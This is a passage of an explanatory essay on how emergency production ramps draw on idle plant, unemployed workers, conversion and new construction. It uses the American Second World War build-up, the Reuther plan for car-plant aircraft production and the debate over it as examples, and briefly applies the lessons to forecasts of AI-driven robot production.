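# Converting existing factories or building new ones in emergency production ramps

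## The sources of extra output in an emergency

A ramp is a rapid, planned increase in the output of one or more products. An emergency ramp begins when a war, epidemic or natural disaster creates a need that ordinary production cannot meet, and a government tries to meet it within months or a few years. The best-known case is the American build-up of 1939 to 1945, when war production rose from about 2 percent of national output to 40 percent, according to figures collected by the historian Christopher Tassava.

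An emergency ramp is larger than the ordinary fluctuations in a factory's orders. Hacker (2025) warns in *Arsenal of Democracy*, a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, that a long war between the United States and China would require munitions production "far beyond surge capacity", which is roughly what existing lines could produce if run more intensively. Running existing lines more intensively is only one of six ways to increase output.

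The quickest source of extra output is usually fuller use of existing factories. A company can restart an idle line or add a shift with the building, the machines and often the suppliers already in place. Conversion means retooling an existing factory, idle or busy, to make a different product. The walls and power supply stay, but the company may have to move, modify or remove many of the machine tools (machines that cut and shape metal parts, including parts of other machines).

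New plant can be either an extension or a greenfield plant. An extension adds floor space and equipment to a plant that already makes the product, so experienced managers and workers are on hand. A greenfield plant is built on a site that had no factory. Both involve a construction lag, the time between committing resources to new plant and the first output from it. During that lag, the project uses steel, machinery and builders.

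Extra labor can come from the unemployed, people who had not been looking for work, longer hours, or other employers. Higher productivity means getting more output from the same plant and people. Economists often measure it as total factor productivity, which is output per unit of combined labor and capital.

### The output identity

A simple identity ties these sources together:

output = capacity × utilization × output per unit of capacity used

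or, in symbols, Q = K × u × a.

In its *Capacity and Capacity Utilization Methodology*, the Federal Reserve aims to measure capacity as "sustainable maximum output", the most a plant can keep producing on a realistic work schedule, with normal downtime and enough inputs to run the equipment in place. Capacity utilization is actual output as a share of that maximum. To separate the effect of better methods from that of additional plant, let K be the output the installed plant could sustain with the methods in use when the ramp began, and let a be the multiplier for improvements in methods since then. The multiplier a starts at 1 and rises as the plants learn, and the sustainable maximum at any later date is K × a.

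For small changes the growth rates add up: the growth of output is roughly the growth of capacity plus the growth of utilization plus the growth of output per unit of capacity used. In a ramp the changes are large, so the factors have to be multiplied instead. Three increases of 10 percent each give 33 percent, not 30. (The sum is exact if one adds the logarithms of the factors.)

Fuller use of existing plants raises utilization (u). Extensions and greenfield plants raise capacity (K), and so does conversion, though it lowers the capacity for whatever the factory used to make. Productivity gains raise output per unit of capacity in use (a). Labor has no separate term because workers are needed both to raise u and to staff any addition to K. The same output can also be written as workers × hours per worker × output per hour. Because both formulas describe the same goods, crediting a ramp with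 a gain from idle machines and then adding a gain from the unemployed people who ran them would be double counting.

The identity holds by definition, so it cannot reveal causes, and its terms do not move independently. Ilzetzki's *Learning by Necessity* uses archival records of American aircraft production in the Second World War and finds that government orders raised total factor productivity, with the gains concentrated in the plants under the tightest capacity constraints. In those plants, a high *u* raises *a*.

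### How far idle plant can go

Suppose a sector adds no plant and gains nothing from learning, so K and a stay fixed. Its output is then proportional to its utilization, which cannot exceed 100 percent of the sustainable maximum. A sector that starts at utilization u can therefore multiply its output by at most 1/u.

Statistical agencies routinely calculate capacity by dividing current output by the utilization rate. In the Federal Reserve's example, a production index of 100 and a utilization rate of 80 percent imply a capacity of 100/0.8 = 125. The U.S. Census Bureau, in its *Instructions for the Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization* (2010), tells a plant with $1.2 million of quarterly output at 80 percent of capacity to report $1.5 million as its full capability. In both examples, output could rise by 25 percent before reaching capacity.

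American manufacturing ran at an average of 78.2 percent of capacity between 1972 and 2024, according to the Federal Reserve's *Capacity Utilization Explanatory Notes*. In theory, running at full capacity would raise output 28 percent above that average. The practical limit is lower, since manufacturing as a whole has exceeded 90 percent only in wartime and no broad group of industries has ever reached 100 percent. Going from 78.2 to 90 percent would raise output by 15 percent.

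Suppose a country's ship-engine plants could sustain 1,000 engines a month but make only 600, or 60 percent of capacity. The government now wants 6,000 a month, ten times current output.

- Full use of the existing plants brings output to 1,000, a factor of 1.67. A further factor of 6 is still missing.
- Suppose that experience and better methods raise output per unit of capacity by half. The missing factor falls to 4.
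- The sector therefore needs four times its original plant. It must convert or build enough to make 3,000 engines a month by the old methods, or 4,500 by the new ones.

If utilization stalls at 90 percent, the sector needs 4.4 times its original plant. Idle capacity accounts for 22 percent of the tenfold rise, productivity for 18 percent and added plant for 60 percent, measured on a logarithmic scale so that the order of the steps doesn't affect the shares.

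A second invented sector also makes 600 engines a month but has no idle plant. To reach the same target with the same gain in productivity, it has to add capacity for 3,400 engines a month by the old methods, while the first sector had to add 3,000. Having 40 percent of its plant idle therefore saved the first sector about an eighth of the building and converting. It also saved time, because the extra 400 engines a month could arrive while the new plants were still under construction. Idle capacity alone can be enough for a modest ramp, such as a 50 percent rise in the first sector's output, but its share of the extra output shrinks as the target grows.

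The limit applies only under a "realistic work schedule". The Census Bureau also asks plants for a higher figure, national emergency production, which is the most a plant could sustain for a year or more during a military mobilization or after a natural disaster. Managers are to assume that the plant runs as close as possible to 168 hours a week, and they may count on a different mix of products, more subcontracting and machines that would need extensive reconditioning. The survey still asks the question, and the Defense Department uses the replies to judge whether industry could meet demand in an emergency, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization FAQs*.

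A plant that normally runs two eight-hour shifts, five days a week, operates for 80 hours a week. Running around the clock would give it 168 hours, or 2.1 times as many, before any downtime. If emergency capacity is m times ordinary capacity, the limit becomes m/u. If all the hypothetical engine plants could double their hours, their limit would rise from 1.67 to 3.3, and the further increase needed to reach the tenfold target would fall from a factor of 6 to a factor of 3.

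The emergency figure, summed across plants, may well exceed what the country could produce, because each manager assumes that labor, materials and utilities are fully available to the plant and its suppliers. One plant can often find enough workers for a night shift, but all plants can do so at once only if enough people are free to work.

### The same limit for labor

If 14 percent of the labor force is unemployed, hiring all the unemployed would raise employment by about 16 percent (1/0.86 ≈ 1.16). If hours per worker and output per hour stay the same, the whole economy's output can grow by no more than that.

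The figure is close to the American one at the start of the build-up. Tassava's table, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, shows 47.5 million people employed and 8.1 million unemployed in 1940, which gives an unemployment rate of 14.6 percent and a limit of 17 percent. He also reports an estimate by the economist Michael Darby of about 5.3 million unemployed in the summer of that year, which would lower the limit to about 11 percent.

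The limit on labor is less rigid than the limit on machines, because people can work longer and some who were not looking for a job will take one. If a hypothetical economy hires all of its unemployed, who make up 14 percent of the labor force, and lengthens the average week from 40 hours to 45, total hours rise by 31 percent. That is a large gain for a nation but far less than a tenfold increase.

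When unemployment is 14 percent, hiring everyone who is out of work could raise national output by only a sixth, but the same workers could staff a much larger expansion of a single industry. If engine builders employ 1 percent of the labor force, they need only another 9 percent to increase their staff tenfold. Idle machines are less flexible, since an idle textile mill cannot produce engines until someone converts it.

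At full employment, nearly everyone who wants work has it, so employers must fill new jobs with people from other jobs or new entrants to the workforce. The engine builders would still need their 9 percent, and most of those people would have to leave other jobs.

### Slack and diversion

Slack is idle plant and unemployed people who want work. Diversion means moving workers, materials or plant already in use from civilian to emergency production. A busy car plant that switches to making tanks is an example of diversion, because the country loses the cars it would have made. If the same plant had been shut for lack of customers, reopening it to make tanks would not have reduced car production.

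It is easy to blur the two, because conversion can go with either. What happens inside the factory and what state the factory was in beforehand are separate matters:

| | The plant was idle | The plant was busy |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps its product | Slack: a closed steel mill relights its furnaces | Diversion: a truck plant sells to the army instead of to farmers |
| It changes its product | Slack and conversion: a closed car plant reopens to make tanks | Diversion and conversion: a working car plant stops making cars and makes tanks |

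New construction draws on the same two pools. The builders of a greenfield plant were either out of work or building something else.

Telling whether a country raised emergency output by using idle resources or by diverting them from civilian production requires looking at civilian output too. Suppose an economy produces 95 units of civilian goods and 5 of emergency goods, then triples its emergency output to 15. Civilian output might stay at 95 if the economy used idle resources, or fall to 85 if it had none and diverted resources already in use.

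By that test, the American record shows signs of both. Gropman, in *Industrial Mobilization*, points out that total output rose by 52 percent between 1939 and 1944 and that even consumer spending increased, which happened in no other country at war. He adds that 5 million Americans were still unemployed at the end of 1941. Facts like these underlie the popular view of the war effort, which The American Prospect calls a "mobilization of an idle economy". Yet the car companies did not fully convert until 1942, and Tassava explains that executives in many industries had resisted because they feared losing customers to competitors who went on making civilian goods. These companies still had civilian customers, so they were not idle. Hacker credits the build-up to a reserve of "latent commercial industrial capacity available for conversion", a phrase that covers both closed and busy factories.

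A fully employed economy has almost no slack, but it has many plants it could divert to emergency production, so the 1/u limit does not settle how fast it can ramp. If an emergency sector grows from 2 to 20 percent of national output while the total stays constant, its output rises tenfold and everything else falls by about 18 percent. How quickly that can happen depends on how many existing machines suit the new product, how long retooling takes, and whether the government can make people go without other goods. A country with slack can avoid most of the cuts to other output, but it still has to retool its idle plants unless they already make the right product.

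The distinction now also matters for forecasts of very fast physical growth from AI, because they cite the Second World War as a precedent. In the scenario *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues imagine superintelligent AIs converting existing factories to make robots about five times as fast as car factories switched to planes and tanks during the war, a pace they consider reasonable but very uncertain. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) uses wartime fighters, tanks and synthetic rubber among its guides to how robot output might respond to a sudden jump in demand. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. He expects the early build-out to rely both on resources diverted from consumption and on more output from idle and underused factories.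 The American ramp-up of the 1940s is a poor guide to an economy with few idle plants or unemployed workers if its speed came mainly from such slack, but a much better one if it came from converting busy factories, building new ones and learning to run them well.

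## Idle factories and unemployed workers in the American build-up

In early 1939 the American economy was producing about 78 percent of what it could have produced under normal peacetime conditions, according to *The End of the Great Depression 1939-41* (Gordon and Krenn, 2010). Using its idle resources fully could therefore have raised output by about 28 percent. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that adults at the time were working only four-fifths as many hours as in 1929 and that industrial production was still 10 percent below its 1929 peak. By the spring of 1940, when France fell and Congress began to approve much larger defense budgets, output had reached 83 percent of potential, and full use of resources would have added 21 percent.

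Steel is the only important industry for which Gordon and Krenn could compare production with capacity. The mills used 39.6 percent of their capacity in 1938 and 82.1 percent in 1940. An index of manufacturing output in Tassava shows steel production rising by 31 percent between 1939 and 1940, which suggests that the mills ran at roughly 63 percent in 1939 if their capacity hardly changed. Some mills had been idle for years. Gordon and Krenn (2014), in a revised version of *The End of the Great Depression 1939-41*, retell the story of a Pittsburgh woman who was startled by smoke behind her house in December 1939. She hadn't known there was a steel mill there, because it had not run for ten years.

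### Who counted as unemployed

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1935 to date*, the usual source for unemployment, shows that 9.5 million people, or 17.2 percent of the civilian labor force, were out of work in 1939. That figure includes people on work relief, who had government-paid jobs in programs such as the Works Progress Administration. About 3.25 million of the 9.5 million were on work relief at the start of the year, according to the Cato Institute.

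Economists disagree about whether to count relief workers as unemployed. Darby (1976) explains in *Three-and-a-Half Million U.S. Employees Have Been Mislaid* that the official series measured how many normal jobs the economy would have to create, while the more familiar definition counts people who are looking for a job. Treating relief workers as employed lowers the unemployment rates for 1934 to 1941 by 4 to 7 percentage points. For 1941, Darby's rate is 6.0 percent, compared with the official 9.9 percent.

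Darby's definition is closer to the modern one, but the official count is the better guide to how many people a ramp could draw on. Relief jobs paid less than average, and Gordon and Krenn point out that relief workers eagerly took private jobs once these appeared. They were not entirely idle, though, because when they were hired away the country lost whatever they would have built on relief.

### From rehiring to new entrants

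The official yearly averages show how quickly employers absorbed the unemployed (all figures except the rate are in millions):

| Year | Civilian labor force | Employed | Unemployed | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 55.23 | 45.75 | 9.48 | 17.2% |
| 1940 | 55.64 | 47.52 | 8.12 | 14.6% |
| 1941 | 55.91 | 50.35 | 5.56 | 9.9% |
| 1942 | 56.41 | 53.75 | 2.66 | 4.7% |
| 1943 | 55.54 | 54.47 | 1.07 | 1.9% |
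| 1944 | 54.63 | 53.96 | 0.67 | 1.2% |

Some companies ran their plants much longer early in the build-up. Machine-tool factories were working 24 hours a day, seven days a week by January 1941, according to Gordon and Krenn. With so many people available, factories could staff extra shifts by hiring rather than by lengthening the hours of their existing staff. United Aircraft's engine division, for example, quadrupled its employment between mid-1939 and mid-1940.

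Until 1942, most of the additional workers came from unemployment. Civilian employment rose by 8.0 million between 1939 and 1942, while unemployment fell by 6.8 million, equal to 85 percent of the increase. The civilian labor force grew by only 1.2 million.

After that, employers and the military had to look elsewhere for people. The number of civilians outside the labor force fell by 3.6 million between 1942 and 1944, although some of these people went straight into uniform. The number of women in the labor force grew from 14.1 million in 1940 to 19.4 million in 1944. Tassava counts 3.5 million women who would not otherwise have looked for work and 3.25 million young people who came of age after Pearl Harbor. About two million women worked in war industries, half of them in aerospace, but most working women still had clerical and service jobs. Some workers also came from farms, where employment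 fell by half a million between 1939 and 1943 while other civilian employment rose by more than nine million.

The armed forces took most of the new supply. They grew from 458,000 people in June 1940 to 1.8 million a year later and 11.5 million in 1944. A table in Gordon and Krenn makes it possible to see where everyone came from and went between 1940 and 1944:

- Unemployment fell by 7.45 million, and the total labor force, including the military, grew by 9.98 million. Together these supplied 17.4 million people.
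- The armed forces absorbed 10.99 million of them, and civilian employers the other 6.44 million.

The unemployed supplied about 43 percent of the additional people, and new entrants supplied the rest. Because the military took more people than had entered the labor force, the civilian labor force was a million smaller in 1944 than in 1940. Gordon and Krenn calculate that 6.4 million extra civilian workers were far too few to have made all the war goods the government bought, which means many others must have switched from civilian production.

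### Full plants while workers were still idle

Some plants were full long before the unemployed had found work. In April 1940, when about one worker in seven was still officially unemployed, *Fortune* reported that toolmakers were already running close to capacity. A year later, one company in Springfield, Vermont, was making 5 percent of the country's machine tools. Its owner described demand as "now infinite", and its delivery times had grown from six months to eight and then to a year.

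Steel mills ran at 97.3 percent of capacity in 1941, as high as in any later year of the war. Output still rose by another 15 percent between 1941 and 1944, but only because companies and the government added capacity.

The evidence for aluminum is weaker because it comes from press reports. In May 1941 *Fortune* reported that warplanes had first claim on the metal and that makers of kettles, zippers and car pistons had to wait for what was left. *The End of the Great Depression* (2011), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, states that durable-goods industries of all types were at 100 percent of capacity by June 1941. The study itself can't establish this, because its only utilization rates are for steel. Still, consumers bought fewer durable goods in the second half of 1941 even though demand was high, and by the fall the government was restricting car production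 and nonessential building to save materials.

Idle workers could not make up for these shortages, because most production needs labor, machines and materials in fairly fixed proportions. In the simplest case,

output = min(L/l, K/k, M/m),

where L, K and M are the available labor, machine time and materials, and l, k and m are the amounts that each unit of output requires. The scarcest input sets the limit.

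Imagine a workshop with 100 lathes, each with one operator, that runs a single shift. If it hires 200 more people and runs three shifts, it can triple its output, provided it also gets three times as much steel. If it can get only 50 percent more steel, it has useful work for only 50 of the recruits. An economy with high unemployment can therefore still have very little ability to produce more of the things it needs.

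Real production is more flexible than this. In the winter of 1940-41 the army needed camps for more than a million draftees, and it found 400,000 construction workers, about 1 percent of the labor force, to build them. Private building had been depressed for so long that workers and most materials were plentiful, but boilers, furnaces and laundry machines were in short supply. One camp manager rented four railroad locomotives and connected them to the heating pipes. Finding a substitute for aluminum in an aircraft is much harder.

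Shortages could also put people out of work. Leon Henderson, director of the Office of Price Administration, warned in July 1941 that manufacturers who suddenly lost their aluminum faced bankruptcy, and that whole communities lost their payrolls. Some workers may therefore have been idle in 1941 because plants elsewhere were running at full capacity.

Unemployed workers also often lived far from the new jobs. Carpenters and plumbers were almost impossible to hire near the new camps, even while millions were unemployed nationally. Aircraft employment in Los Angeles County rose from 12,000 in October 1938 to 57,000 in early 1941, far more jobs than local aircraft workers could fill. Tassava reports that about 15 million civilians moved to another county during the war, and that the combined population of Washington, Oregon and California grew from 9.8 million in 1940 to 13.1 million in 1945.

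The shipbuilding plans of mid-1941 called for quadrupling building capacity and training 450,000 new shipyard workers, according to a *Fortune* article that Gordon and Krenn cite. The yards eased the training problem partly by welding hulls instead of riveting them and building many copies of a few standard ships, so a newcomer could learn one repeated task instead of a whole trade. Hundreds of thousands of women and minority workers joined a workforce that had been entirely white and male.

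### What the shortages did to the effect of government spending

Gordon and Krenn wanted to know how much total output rises when a government spends more. Economists call this the spending multiplier, which is the change in GDP divided by the change in government spending that caused it. Private spending also rises if the multiplier is above 1, but falls if it is below 1, because part of what the government buys would otherwise have gone to other buyers.

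The build-up looked like a good test because federal defense spending jumped from $2.5 billion in 1940 to $14.3 billion in 1941 for reasons that had little to do with the economy. Annual data can't show what happened within 1941, so Gordon and Krenn built quarterly figures going back to 1919, using monthly series such as department-store sales and factory employment to divide up the annual totals. They used 1937 prices because 2005 prices would have raised the government's share of GDP in 1941 from 21 to 30 percent.

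The estimate of potential output assumes steady growth between years when the economy was neither depressed nor overheated. The two such years on either side of the build-up are 1928 and 1950. The gap between actual and potential output closely follows the share of people with jobs, which is an independent check on the method.

The statistical model is a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each variable from the recent past of all of them. It has five variables: government spending, all other spending, the money supply, the ratio of the money supply to the monetary base, and the Federal Reserve's discount rate. Gordon and Krenn estimated it on data from the second quarter of 1920 to the third quarter of 1941. They then compared two forecasts, one with no surprises at all and one that included the unexpected changes in government spending:

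multiplier = (Y₁ − Y₀) / (G₁ − G₀)

Y is GDP and G is government spending. The subscript 1 marks the forecast with the spending surprises, and the subscript 0 marks the forecast without them.

From the second quarter of 1940 to the second quarter of 1941, the multiplier was 1.80, meaning that each additional dollar of government spending came with 80 cents of additional private spending. When Gordon and Krenn extended the calculation by two quarters, to the end of 1941, the multiplier fell to 0.88, and each additional dollar of government spending reduced private spending by 12 cents. They attribute the change to the shortages. Higher interest rates, the usual reason government spending crowds out private spending, can't explain the change because the discount rate stayed at 1.0 percent throughout.

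The exact numbers are uncertain. In their 2014 revision, Gordon and Krenn also used quarterly data that the economist Valerie Ramey had compiled independently, which gave a multiplier of 3.2 for the earlier period. They settled on an average of 2.5, compared with 0.9 for the period to the end of 1941. The multiplier fell in every variant they tried, though it stayed above 1 in some.

The government also paid for many of the new war plants, which the national accounts record as government spending rather than private investment. This would have lowered the measured multiplier in late 1941 even if no plant had been full. The model is sensitive to its sample period. In the 2010 version, government spending explains 89 percent of the recovery between early 1939 and late 1941, but only 28 percent if the data end one quarter earlier. The fall in the multiplier fits well with the reports of full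 factories, but its size is best treated as a rough estimate.

### The recovery and the date at which slack ran out

Whether war orders ended the Depression is a separate, older dispute. As Gordon and Krenn recount, Christina Romer argued in 1992 that fiscal policy contributed almost nothing to the recovery before 1942. In her view, gold flowing in from Europe expanded the money supply and pushed real interest rates below zero. Bradford De Long and Lawrence Summers had argued in 1988 that the economy made up more than five-sixths of its lost output before the war began, and that little of this had to do with the war. J. R. Vernon disagreed with all three in 1994, attributing more than 80 percent of the growth in 1941 to federal policies connected with the war.

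Part of this disagreement is about when the war began for the American economy. De Long and Summers date it from Pearl Harbor, in December 1941. But total government spending had already risen from 11.5 percent of potential output in the second quarter of 1940 to 25.6 percent in the last quarter of 1941. Military orders could therefore have contributed a great deal to the recovery even if it was nearly complete by Pearl Harbor.

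The timing also supports Gordon and Krenn. The money supply grew at about 11 percent a year both before and after mid-1940, while growth in current-price GDP jumped from 8 to 22 percent a year. Money explains the slow recovery up to mid-1940 fairly well, and in their model it accounts for all of it. But only about a fifth of the recovery had happened by then. It is hard to see why steady monetary growth would have had so much more effect just as defense orders surged.

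In Gordon and Krenn's original figures, the economy returned to its potential output on about October 8, 1941, though they give the exact date as a joke. In the revised figures, it did so a few weeks before Pearl Harbor. Potential output plausibly grew more slowly in the 1930s than the steady rate they assume, given how little companies invested. If so, the slack ran out even earlier.

Unemployed workers took longer to absorb than idle factories. Estimates of unemployment around the time of Pearl Harbor range from the Cato Institute's 3.4 million to Gropman's 5 million. The unemployment rate averaged 4.7 percent in 1942 and did not fall below 2 percent until 1943. Spare capacity therefore ran out at different times across the economy. Machine-tool makers were nearly at capacity in the spring of 1940, steel mills by the spring of 1941 and the economy as a whole by late 1941, but employers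 could still hire from the unemployed through 1942. According to the index in Tassava, munitions output averaged about four times its 1939 level in 1941 and was 38 times that level by 1943.

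## Converting a civilian factory

Part of the rise in munitions output after 1941 came from factories that had been making consumer goods, and the car industry was one of the largest sources. *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek 2026), a study of wartime conversion for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, reports that the industry employed 516,000 people and sold 3.7 million vehicles in 1940. No carmaker was producing military equipment before 1939, so the industry could deliver weapons only by converting its plants or running new ones.

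### The steps of a conversion

A company that converts a factory first stops making the old product, or confines it to part of the building, and clears the floor. Some factories have little to clear. A British factory that made metal eyelets for shoes and corsets began making aircraft rivets on almost the same machines, according to the Office for Emergency Management's *Conversion* (1942), a booklet for American manufacturers and workers. British stove factories had a much harder time because nobody could find a war use for much of their machinery. Managers stored it and brought in other machines. The factories kept their buildings, management and trained workers.

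The next job is to decide which machines can stay. An ordinary lathe can cut parts for many products. A press can stamp car doors or wing panels if it has the right die, the shaped block that forms the metal. Other machines need new jigs, which guide the cutting tool, or new fixtures, which hold the part in place. But a machine built for one operation on one engine may be useless for anything else.

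American car plants had many of these single-purpose machines because they made so many identical cars. British carmakers had shorter runs and less standardized models, so they had less reason to buy specialized machines, and they converted more easily. In early 1942 the Office for Emergency Management divided the American industry's facilities into three parts:

- About 25 percent were already making military trucks, jeeps and similar vehicles.
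- Another 25 percent consisted of machinery too specialized for war work.
- The remaining 50 percent needed extensive retooling, and even then could not start production without additional machines from elsewhere.

The company then has to design and order whatever is missing. Wanek reports that Ford had to design 8,128 new machine tools to make aircraft engines. Companies could also borrow or buy machines from each other, but one firm's spare machines rarely made a complete set. Philip Reed of the War Production Board, the agency that ran the war economy from January 1942, described searching several companies, or even several industries, for machines that would "go together and make a unit". His account is in the Board's *Converting Industry* (1942), the transcript of a conference with trade-paper editors.

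Meanwhile, workers had to learn new jobs. Some needed only an explanation of the new process, while others needed weeks of study and practice. Retooling also required more skilled toolmakers than usual, so companies moved assembly-line workers into rough tool work, moved the people already doing that work to finer jobs, and left the most precise work to their best machinists. Thousands of other workers had nothing to do until the new lines were ready, and President Roosevelt asked Congress to pay them in the meantime.

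A factory is usually still far from its full production rate when it finishes its first product. Workers are slow at first, some parts don't fit, and the customer may change the design. Ford's B-24 bomber went through 372 changes to its initial design, which took the company 48,000 hours of engineering and 290,000 hours of retooling, or about 170 years of work for one person. Ford limited the disruption by building the bombers in blocks, finishing a set number to the old design while it prepared the line for the new one.

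Conversion could take from a few weeks to many months, but the factory can keep making its old product for part of that time. Suppose a company needs three months to design its tools, six months to get them made, and two months to clear the floor and install them. If it stops making its old product on the first day, it produces nothing for 11 months, but if it keeps the old line running until the tools arrive, it produces nothing for only two. Either way, the first weapon comes out after 11 months.

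A factory can therefore keep making civilian goods without delaying its conversion, as long as this doesn't use up the toolmakers or materials that the new product needs. Reed thought it "immensely reasonable" for companies to make peacetime goods in the meantime, mostly from materials in stock, if they had a firm conversion schedule. In Detroit, however, conversion and car production needed the same toolmakers. Every year the car companies put thousands of them to work on the next year's models.

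### Reuther's plan for 500 planes a day

In December 1940, Walter Reuther proposed using those toolmakers to convert idle car machinery to aircraft production. Reuther, who was 33, ran the General Motors department of the United Automobile Workers union. Philip Murray, president of the union's federation, the Congress of Industrial Organizations, sent the plan to Roosevelt. The text is in *Reuther Plan; FDR Library and National Archives Files* (1940), a collection of archival papers. Reuther promised 500 fighters a day after six months of preparation, without reducing total car production. He argued that new aircraft factories would need at least 18 months before they produced anything.

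The plan rested on Reuther's estimate that the car industry was using no more than half of its capacity. He calculated that it could make 8 million cars a year, but it was making about 4 million. Most of the unused capacity was seasonal. Plants ran at 80 to 90 percent of capacity for a few months, then slowed down, and many closed while they changed models. At full speed, Nash could have built its year's output in 49½ working days, and Dodge in 111. Reuther reasoned that if companies spread production evenly over the year, they could build the same number of cars with fewer machines and convert the rest.

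Reuther supported the estimate with examples from individual plants. Chevrolet's engine plant in Flint was making 282 engines an hour at the peak of the season, compared with 380 in 1937, and one of its four lines was idle. The company's forge in Detroit was running at about 60 percent of capacity. At full capacity, he claimed, it could supply the forgings for 500 aircraft engines a day and still make enough for a million cars a year. The Fisher Body plant in Cleveland was using 40 percent of its capacity, although its largest presses cost as much as $175,000 each and would be slow to replace.

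Reuther argued that car engines and aircraft engines need the same basic machines, such as lathes, grinders and gear cutters, and differ mainly in the dies, jigs and fixtures attached to them. His best evidence was General Motors' Cadillac plant, which was already making some of the most difficult parts of the Allison aircraft engine, doing much of the work on retooled Cadillac machinery.

He wanted the industry to postpone its next models by six months, which would free 12,000 to 15,000 skilled mechanics to make the new tooling. Many toolmakers were underemployed between model changes anyway. Fisher Body's Plant 23 in Detroit, the largest tool and die shop in the world, had employed 1,400 toolmakers at its peak in 1931 but only 175 in December 1940.

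A nine-person board, with three members each from government, management and labor, would run the program. Its engineers would survey every plant, break the plane down into parts, and assign each part to a factory with suitable spare machines. Workers would assemble the engines in the empty Hupmobile car plant in Detroit and put the planes together in cheap hangars at nearby airports. Reuther expected the first few thousand planes to have defects, but thought they could serve as training planes.

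Jerome Frank, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and a group of officials questioned Reuther about the plan for several hours. Frank told Roosevelt that they were all greatly impressed, and warned that the carmakers would start tooling for their new models within a few weeks. Roosevelt passed the memo to William Knudsen, the former president of General Motors who was leading the production effort, and asked to discuss it with him. The government never adopted the plan.

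### The objections

Knudsen replied to Murray that the country most needed bombers. Charles Wilson, by then president of General Motors, made a broader version of this argument when he debated Reuther in March 1942. In the transcript, *Debate; Reuther Plan* (1942), Wilson pointed out that the military needed 35 to 40 types of aircraft and that Reuther had not specified the engine, size or armament of his fighter. Reuther's 500 planes a day would have exceeded the President's 1943 target for all types combined. This is a strong objection to the number but a weaker one to the method, because a board could have assigned bomber parts in the same way. Knudsen had asked the carmakers in October 1940 to make bomber parts.

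The technical dispute was about how much the machines had in common. A car engine of the time delivered about 100 horsepower, while a combat aircraft engine had to deliver 1,000 to 2,000 and weigh as little as possible. The forging hammers in car plants struck a 12,000-pound blow, but aircraft engine parts required a 40,000-pound one. These figures come from a list of objections the union compiled in January 1941, included with a radio address by Reuther (1940) in *Speeches; Aircraft Production*.

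By the time of the debate, Reuther could cite the union's survey of an aircraft-engine plant at Ford. He claimed that 85 percent of the plant's machines were of kinds that car plants could convert by retooling. Joseph Geschelin, a technical editor in the audience, objected that a "crankshaft lathe" for a Cadillac and one for an aircraft engine shared a name but were different machines. Reuther agreed that they were different, because an aircraft crankshaft is too large for a car lathe, and said the aircraft lathe belonged to the other 15 percent. But without that lathe, a plant could not deliver any engines, however many of its other machines were suitable. Wilson added that very few of the industry's large presses could make wings or fuselages.

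Wanek reports that the carmakers also told the government that many of their buildings were unsuitable for large military equipment, which needed bigger and stronger structures. Reuther's plan partly avoided this problem by keeping only parts and subassemblies in the car plants and moving final assembly to hangars. This division of work was easier for a small fighter than for a heavy bomber. Tanks also needed a different factory layout from cars and many more machine tools.

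Aluminum was a harder limit than Reuther's supporters admitted. The union blamed the shortage on the officials and companies responsible for the supply, and suggested replacing aluminum with iron in car parts. That could have saved little. When carmakers later agreed to cut output by a fifth, they released 5,500 tons of aluminum, according to Time's *Autos Quotas in Detroit*, which implies that the whole industry was using about 27,500 tons a year. Even at one ton per fighter, a low assumption, all of that aluminum would have lasted 55 days at 500 planes a day, so the country needed new smelters whether or not it converted car plants.

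Critics also estimated that building 500 planes a day would take a million workers, more than twice the car industry's workforce at the time. Their estimate assumed the aircraft industry's existing labor-intensive methods, but mass production would have required fewer hours per plane. Reuther had counted at least 100,000 former car workers who were unemployed or on work relief. With so many people still out of work, finding workers would have been easier than training them and bringing them to Detroit.

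Reuther's plan depended on a frozen design, because dies and fixtures are worth making only if they produce the same part many times. But air forces wanted to improve their planes as they learned from combat. Reuther answered in 1942 that the aircraft industry was already making fewer types of plane because mass production required it. Ford's experience with the B-24 suggests that both sides were partly right. Design changes were expensive, but a company could still mass-produce an aircraft if it introduced them in batches.

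### Why companies did not convert alone

Cars were profitable again after the Depression. The industry's sales rose from 2 million in 1938 to 3.8 million in 1941, while military contracts were risky and might end at any time. Converting meant paying for tools and training that would have little use after the war. Executives also feared losing customers to competitors, a danger no company could remove by itself without an order to the whole industry.

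Specialized machines made the decision to convert more expensive. *Displaced Capital* (Ramey and Shapiro, 2001) tracked equipment from American aerospace plants that closed in the 1990s. Even adjusted for age, the equipment sold for much less than its replacement cost, and the most specialized equipment lost the most value. In an earlier version of the study, equipment that left the aerospace industry sold for about a third of its estimated replacement cost. Closing the plants and selling the machines also took several years.

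Those sales took place in a shrinking industry in peacetime, so the discount doesn't measure how useful the machines would have been in a war. A lathe sold for a third of its original price may cut metal just as well for its new owner. But a carmaker that gave up a specialized production line could expect to lose much of what it had paid for it, and would have to buy the same line or a similar one after the war.

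Aircraft companies feared new competitors, so they opposed Air Corps proposals to give carmakers trial orders, according to *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. Such orders paid a manufacturer to make a small quantity of an unfamiliar weapon, so that it could test its methods before a war. The War Department respected the aircraft companies' wishes until 1940. The Air Corps finally received $11 million in 1941 for trial orders to prepare Ford, Chrysler and Hudson to build heavy bombers.

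Many manufacturers also worried about having too much capacity after the war. Donald Nelson, chairman of the War Production Board, believed this fear had wasted the "golden months" before Pearl Harbor. He meant expansion as well as conversion, since steel, copper and chemical companies could have used the time to build. By February 1942 new construction could no longer add much to that year's output, and the government had to rely on machines already in place.

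### From a voluntary cut to a full stop

The government began to restrict car production eight months before Pearl Harbor. On April 17, 1941, Knudsen asked the carmakers to cut output by 20 percent starting in August, and they largely agreed. General Motors, Ford and Chrysler accepted a 21.5 percent cut and medium-sized companies a 15 percent cut, while the smallest were exempt. Wanek points out that the baseline was a year of record production, so the companies would lose few sales. The companies also tried to build more cars before the cut took effect.

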